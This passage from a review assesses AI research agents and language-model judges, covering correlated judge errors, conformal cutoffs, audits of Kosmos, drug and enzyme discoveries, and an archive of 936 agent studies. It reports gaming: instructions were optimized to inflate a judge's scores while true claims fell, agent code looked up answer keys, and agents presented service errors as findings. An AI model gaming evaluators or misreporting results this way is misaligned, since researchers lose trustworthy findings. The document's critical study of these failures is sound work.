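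The gain depends on very few claims. The model kept 240 hypotheses over 24 runs, but only 93 were distinct. Leaving out the ten claims that contributed most reduced the gain over direct proposals from 1.77 to 0.07, although a gain of 0.48 remained in a comparison with a later batch of direct proposals. The largest contribution came from avoiding one false claim, which the model often made when proposing directly and which the panel had considered 97% likely. That claim missed the two-point threshold on one dataset by 0.07 points. The result covers only one model on one public benchmark, and the model may have seen papers about the benchmark.

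In another part of the study, an optimizer rewrote the instructions for proposing claims to get higher novelty and quality scores from a language-model judge. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68% across three models and two benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, it fell from 87% to 28%. The new instructions banned two types of claim as too obvious to experts, and these were the types most likely to be true.

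### Near-duplicates share their errors

Repeated hypotheses are common when several models work on the same question. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step proposed similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models were about as diverse as human authors, but they, too, rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent, and web search didn't change this. If the effect doesn't exist, even a large number of hypotheses about how it works can all be wrong for that reason.

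The calculation is the same as for cells from one mouse. If whether one hypothesis is true has an average correlation of ρ with whether another is, *k* hypotheses carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred hypotheses are equivalent to about nine. Suppose 20% are false on average. In lists of a hundred independent hypotheses, the false share has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With this correlation it is 13 points, so a laboratory that gets one list could easily find that 7% or 33% of it is false.

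Duplicates also distort the count of discoveries, since one true idea worded twenty ways can be counted as twenty discoveries. An agent should merge equivalent claims before counting them and should not treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

Judges share errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to

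9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. A judge may also share the errors of the model it is checking, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify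 an error shared by all the judges from their scores alone. Finding such an error requires claims whose truth has been established in another way.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

Such claims form a *reference set*. If they are exchangeable with the new claims, a laboratory can use them to choose a cutoff for the judge's score, much as conformal selection does for molecules. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a method of this kind for judges that compare two chatbot answers. For a target error rate α, their rule amounts to choosing the most lenient cutoff at which, in the reference set,

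(wrong verdicts accepted + 1) / (verdicts accepted) ≤ α.

Decoy searches in proteomics use the same kind of rule. At a 10% target, a cutoff that accepts 200 reference verdicts passes if at most 19 are wrong. If no cutoff passes, the judge accepts nothing. In tests with the same target and 1,000 labelled comparisons, 9.7 to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong.

Exchangeability doesn't in general keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α, although Badshah and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a judge is wrong 40% of the time and equally confident in every verdict. With ten reference cases and a 10% target, the cutoff passes only if all ten verdicts are right, which has a probability of about 0.6%. But whenever it passes, 40% of the new verdicts accepted are wrong.

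Exchangeability gives the weaker guarantee that any one new verdict has a probability of at most α of being *both* accepted and wrong. The useless judge satisfies this because it almost always abstains. The difference matters less when the reference set is large and the judge's confidence is informative, as in the tests. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that instead limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, with a chosen confidence such as 95%. The useless judge's lucky 0.6% would fall within the 5% of cases in which that limit is allowed to fail.

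None of these methods makes the judge better. If the target is 10% and only 10% of the claims are sound, a judge like the average model with the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench* would have to abstain on nearly every claim, unless its most confident verdicts were far more accurate than the rest.

### Why novel claims rarely have a reference set

Nobody knows whether a novel claim is true until someone tests it. Checking a language model's judgement on older claims with known outcomes is a poor substitute, because the model may have read the outcomes and would then judge those claims more accurately than new ones. Researchers also tend to test the claims they find most promising, so the tested claims aren't a random sample of what an agent proposes.

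Databases of established facts don't solve this. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes its correct answers from such databases and acknowledges that they can be incomplete or out of date. It also uses the verdict "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that lack substantive evidence. That may be reasonable for checking consensus, but a correct new claim could get the same verdict as a false one.

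Expert panels can label new claims, but reliable labels are hard to get. Baig and colleagues found that researchers initially agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Keeping only proposal pairs with clearly different scores helped raise it to 77%. These filters make the labels more reliable by removing difficult cases, so the remaining proposal pairs are no longer exchangeable with ordinary new proposals. Ho and colleagues likewise left out proposals with middling scores.

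Even a good reference set can go out of date. If an agent learns to write claims that the judge rates highly, as in Yang and Shi's experiment, its new claims will no longer resemble those in the set.

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of the agent's latest claims and testing them by experiment. It would need to test only the sampled claims that the judge accepts at the most lenient cutoff under consideration. For a 10% target, it would have to test at least ten claims if all prove correct, or twenty if one proves wrong. This is feasible when one experiment can settle a claim, but settling a disputed mechanism can take years.

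POPPER's statistical tests don't need a reference set, but its relevance check relies on a language model's judgement, whose error rate is unknown.

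## What audits and laboratory follow-up of working systems show

Only testing a new claim can show whether a judge was right about it, and scientists have now tested some of the claims made by AI research systems. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many hypotheses the system generated and how many of them were selected by people, tested in a laboratory and confirmed. A comparison set is also needed to interpret that rate, because some candidates would succeed whoever chose them.

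### Two audits of Kosmos

Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes a report. Its developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The evaluators only reran the analyses behind these statements, and a chance finding reproduces perfectly on the data that produced it. The 85.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 14.5% of the findings are false discoveries. The figure for interpretations is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 80%.

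A conclusion usually rests on several statements. If 85.5% of data results and 57.9% of interpretations are accurate, and errors are independent, a conclusion that needs three results and one interpretation has all four correct about 36% of the time (0.855³ × 0.579). The developers also presented seven discoveries, but they chose these as highlights, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

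In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the genes Kosmos identified with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets from the same data.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-repair genes predicts the response of the p53 gene network to radiation | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | false |
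| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a certain group of genes | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group of genes | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | uncertain |

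Nusrat and Nusrat count three hypotheses because they treat OGT and CDO1 as one hypothesis with mixed results. The concordance index in the last row measures how well a score ranks patients by how soon their cancer returns, and guessing gives 0.5. Nusrat and Nusrat called the claim in that row uncertain because 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients as strongly.

Calling the first claim "false" is too strong. The correlation pointed the wrong way, so the data don't support the claim, but four cell lines are too few to refute it. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and no result could have been significant at the 5% level.

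The support for CDO1 is weaker than it looks. A share of 0.39% means that 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well or better. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the whole dataset, it could have found a gene this strongly correlated whether or not any gene controls the response. The comparison with random genes would be fair for a gene chosen in advance, but Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos, a limitation they acknowledge. The 12-gene signature has the same problem. Testing CDO1 in new cell lines would avoid it.

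The audit also can't provide an error rate for Kosmos. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 90%, and the audit doesn't report how many other hypotheses Kosmos considered on these problems.

### Drugs proposed by AI and tested on cells

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Google's partners tested some of the existing drugs it suggested as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, or for liver fibrosis (scarring). Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and FutureHouse tested them in its own laboratory.

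| Project | AI suggestions tested | Worked in cells | Non-AI choices tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist, leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | 5 | 3 | none |
| Co-scientist, leukaemia drugs without such evidence | 3 | 1 | none |
| Co-scientist, types of drug for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 | 2, neither worked |
| Robin, first round | 10 | at least 1 | none |

These counts include only shortlisted proposals. Experts helped choose the first five leukaemia drugs from the system's proposals. Without knowing how many proposals they rejected, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the system's ranking and how much from the experts.

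Three successes out of five also do not show that the system chose well. Two of the three successful drugs, binimetinib and pacritinib, were already in use against other cancers, and many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. Testing randomly selected cancer drugs in the same experiment would have shown how many succeed without AI selection.

Only the liver study had such a comparison. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested the system's three choices alongside two that Peltz had picked from the literature. Two of the AI's choices reduced signs of fibrosis, and neither of his did. But if two of the five were going to work regardless of who chose them, there was a 30% chance that both would be among the AI's three. A laboratory would need about 32 candidates in each group to distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 10% with 80% power.

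In Robin's first round, the compound Y-27632 helped retinal cells clear debris. Robin then proposed a second set of molecules, which led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. FutureHouse's announcement omits the number of molecules in that set, so the second round's success rate can't be calculated from it. Both compounds block the same enzyme, so they are closer to one discovery than two. Tests on cells can't show whether ripasudil slows the target disease in people.

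Anthropic's protein design campaign, described at the start of this report, had much better denominators, with 354 confirmed binders among 1,320 designs. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. One of those firms, Adaptyv Bio, writes that Claude models matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks. Comparing results on the same target matters because success varied so much between targets that a field-wide average is a poor guide to any one of them.

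### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an enzyme system found during a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports from the preprint that 949 agent sessions searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters over 21.5 hours.

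| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clusters of reverse transcriptases found | about 200,000 |
| Families of possible partner genes scored | 3,564 |
| Reports sent to human scientists | 19 |
| Systems with announced laboratory results | 1 |

The one system is ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), which combines an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of DNA repeats. The announced results don't show what happened to the other 18 reports, which may have failed or may not have been tested yet, so one success in 19 isn't a success rate.

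Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory work and found that cells turn the repeats into distinct short RNAs, which confirms that the array is active. Constantin adds that the team has not yet shown that the enzyme works or acts on those RNAs. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, as calling the link between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

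An agent that looks at the surroundings of 200,000 enzymes will see many odd patterns. A feature that appears by chance beside one gene in 10,000 will turn up about 20 times. Counting how often similar repeats occur beside randomly chosen virus genes would show how unusual ART is. A pattern that recurs across distantly related viruses would be much stronger evidence than one shared by close relatives.

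The closest thing to a comparison with human researchers was unplanned. A University of Copenhagen scientist said the finding matched his own team's work, and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If he is right about the match, people could find the pattern too.

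His account doesn't establish that the team's work influenced the model. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session transcripts show an agent noticing the repeats while reading the DNA itself. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agent found this array, but they can't show whether something in the training data made the model more likely to consider it important.

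### What a language model adds to a screen

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *CADS*, measured what a language model contributes by running the same search with and without it. They simulated a screen for genes that a line of cancer cells needs to survive, and took the true answers from a public database. Of 18,159 genes, 1,822 were hits. Each search was allowed 480 noisy measurements across 260 genes.

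The language model suggested new genes to measure, and random choices filled any remaining places. A fixed rule decided which genes to measure again. The software gave every gene an e-value and applied e-BH to all 18,159 genes, including those it never measured. At the 10% level, each gene in a list of three discoveries therefore needs an e-value of about 60,500. The software also capped the evidence from each measurement so that the guarantee would hold if up to 10% of readings were corrupted.

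| Source of new genes | True discoveries per search |
|---|---|
| Random choices only | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model | 2.95 |
| The same model, given a list of genes already tested | 5.50 |
| Fixed ranking by importance in other cell lines | 12.65 |

With the basic prompt, the model's net contribution was 0.35 discoveries, with a 95% interval from −1.05 to 1.75. The search made 2.95 discoveries when the model filled 58 of the 260 places and random choices filled the rest, compared with 2.60 when random choices filled them all. The model had suggested 2.15 of the 2.95 first, but its suggestions mostly replaced discoveries that the search would have made anyway, as random choices found only 0.80 in the places left to them.

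Another common test of an AI's contribution is whether it does better with real results than with shuffled ones. This test also failed to isolate the language model's contribution. The search without a model made 2.60 discoveries with real results and none with shuffled ones, because the rule for repeating measurements also uses the results.

In a study designed to prevent false discoveries, Chen and colleagues ran three models and focused on Qwen after seeing that only it clearly benefited from a list of tested genes. The list appeared to add 2.55 discoveries, but in 50 new simulations the benefit shrank to 1.10, and its interval included zero. This is the winner's curse that geneticists found in their own screens.

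The fixed ranking, which used only data from other cell lines and no language model, found more than twice as many genes as Qwen did with the better prompt. All three models had about 7 to 12 billion parameters, so current models might contribute far more, but comparing them with the ranking would still be useful. None of the laboratory projects above tested its candidates against a simple ranking like this.

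### Searching for surprising results

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system that looks for surprises instead of answering a set question. Given a dataset, it generates and tests 500 hypotheses. Before each test, it asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, and afterwards it asks again with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" *k*₁ times out of *n* before the test and *k*₂ times after it, its estimated belief moves from

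(1 + *k*₁) / (2 + *n*) to (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) / (2 + 2*n*).

The result counts as a surprise if it moves the belief across 50%. For example, with ten answers each time, a change from 3 to 9 raises the belief from 33% to 59%. The system organizes its hypotheses in a tree and spends more of its budget on branches that have produced surprises, while still trying others.

On 21 datasets, this method found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with science degrees were surprised by 67% of the findings they rated. Annotators judged about 98% of the 175 experiments they examined to be valid and correctly carried out. But nobody tested the findings on new data, and the method doesn't correct for its 500 tests, so the share of false findings is unknown.

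Rewarding unexpected effects increases the share of findings that are false, because hypotheses that are unlikely to be true produce more false findings for each true one. Suppose the model's beliefs are accurate, and 400 of the 500 hypotheses have a 70% chance of being true while the other 100 have a 10% chance. With 80% power at the 5% level, about 4% of all significant results are false, compared with 36% of the significant results that the model didn't expect.

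If the reward led the system to test 400 unlikely hypotheses and only 100 plausible ones, 18% of all its significant results would be false.

However, a search for surprises need not favor unlikely hypotheses, because it is also a surprise when an expected effect fails to appear. In the example, an unlikely hypothesis produces a surprise about 12% of the time and a plausible one about 43% of the time, so a system that collects surprises would find more by testing plausible hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues indeed found that the model's belief moved from "supported" to "unsupported" more often than the other way.

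The scoring also works against hypotheses that seem very unlikely at the start. With ten answers before and ten after, a hypothesis that starts with four "true" answers needs six afterwards to count as a surprise, while one that starts with none needs all ten. The search's reward is the same for a small change across the 50% line as for a large one.

A surprise about a missing effect can be wrong because the test missed a real effect, an error the false discovery rate doesn't count. In the example, 170 plausible hypotheses fail their tests, but 56 of them are true. If power falls to 50%, the number of surprises rises to 254, and 140 of them are errors of this kind. The reward can therefore favour weak tests, since a study too small to detect a well-known effect will seem to overturn it. One remedy would be to count a missing effect as a surprise only if the test had enough power to find it.

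Selecting for a judge's novelty scores can still go wrong in the way the argument predicts, as it did with Yang and Shi's optimized instructions.

### Papers mined from a health survey

Failing to report how many hypotheses were tested can distort a whole literature. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has collected health data from Americans for decades, and anyone can download the data. Suchak and colleagues (PLOS Biology, 2025) found 341 papers, most of them recent, that used the survey to link a single factor to a single health condition.

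| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The team looked more closely at 28 papers that linked some factor to depression. After a correction for the false discovery rate, 13 of the associations remained significant. The other 15 may still be real, since true effects can miss a corrected threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 5% level would have kept all 28 associations if every p-value had been 0.05 or less, so 15 must have failed because some p-values were higher or because the calculation was stricter. In both cases, a correction based on published results leaves out the associations that researchers tested but didn't publish, so the 13 that passed could also be false discoveries. Many papers also used only some of the available survey years without explaining why, and each choice of years is another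 possible analysis.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and *paper mills*, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, caused much of the growth. They inferred this from the timing and the repetitive format, and did not establish which papers AI helped produce. The timing only partly supports their explanation, because the number of papers had already risen to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Software that downloads and prepares the survey data could have produced the early growth without a language model. The study is good evidence of what happens when testing takes little effort and only positive results get published, but weaker evidence about AI's role.

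### 936 agents that checked one another

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports an experiment in which agents also published their negative results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents in 35 laboratories that worked for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models with up to 14 billion parameters. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The full archive is public, including code, data, reviews and chat logs.

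Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Readers can count the failed hypotheses in this archive, but not those behind the NHANES papers. The count still omits any analyses an agent tried and dropped within a study.

According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory made a total of 32 public corrections to their own work before publishing it. This is encouraging, but the detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many wrong claims the agents made. Planting known errors in some of the studies would have made it possible to measure the rate.

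Checks that ran code worked much better than checks that only read text. Agents traced 1.92 million reported numbers back to output files and reproduced every headline claim they tested. In another case, an agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. The program in one submission looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant.

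The referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions were broken, 52% of those that drew the objection would be broken, so an editor would learn almost nothing from it. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

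A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data.

| Criticism | Scripts run | Main conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' comments were therefore a useful source of tests, even though their verdicts were not useful. An editor who tested only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion.

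Running code checks whether a number is correct, but not what it means. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Some agents mistook technical faults for findings, and one study presented thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. Many agents also ran on the same families of models and missed the same kinds of errors.

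The preprint compares 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the agents' work about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale, and the human work slightly higher for novelty. These ratings deserve caution because the judges read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judges failed to handle scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Maier reports that papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.
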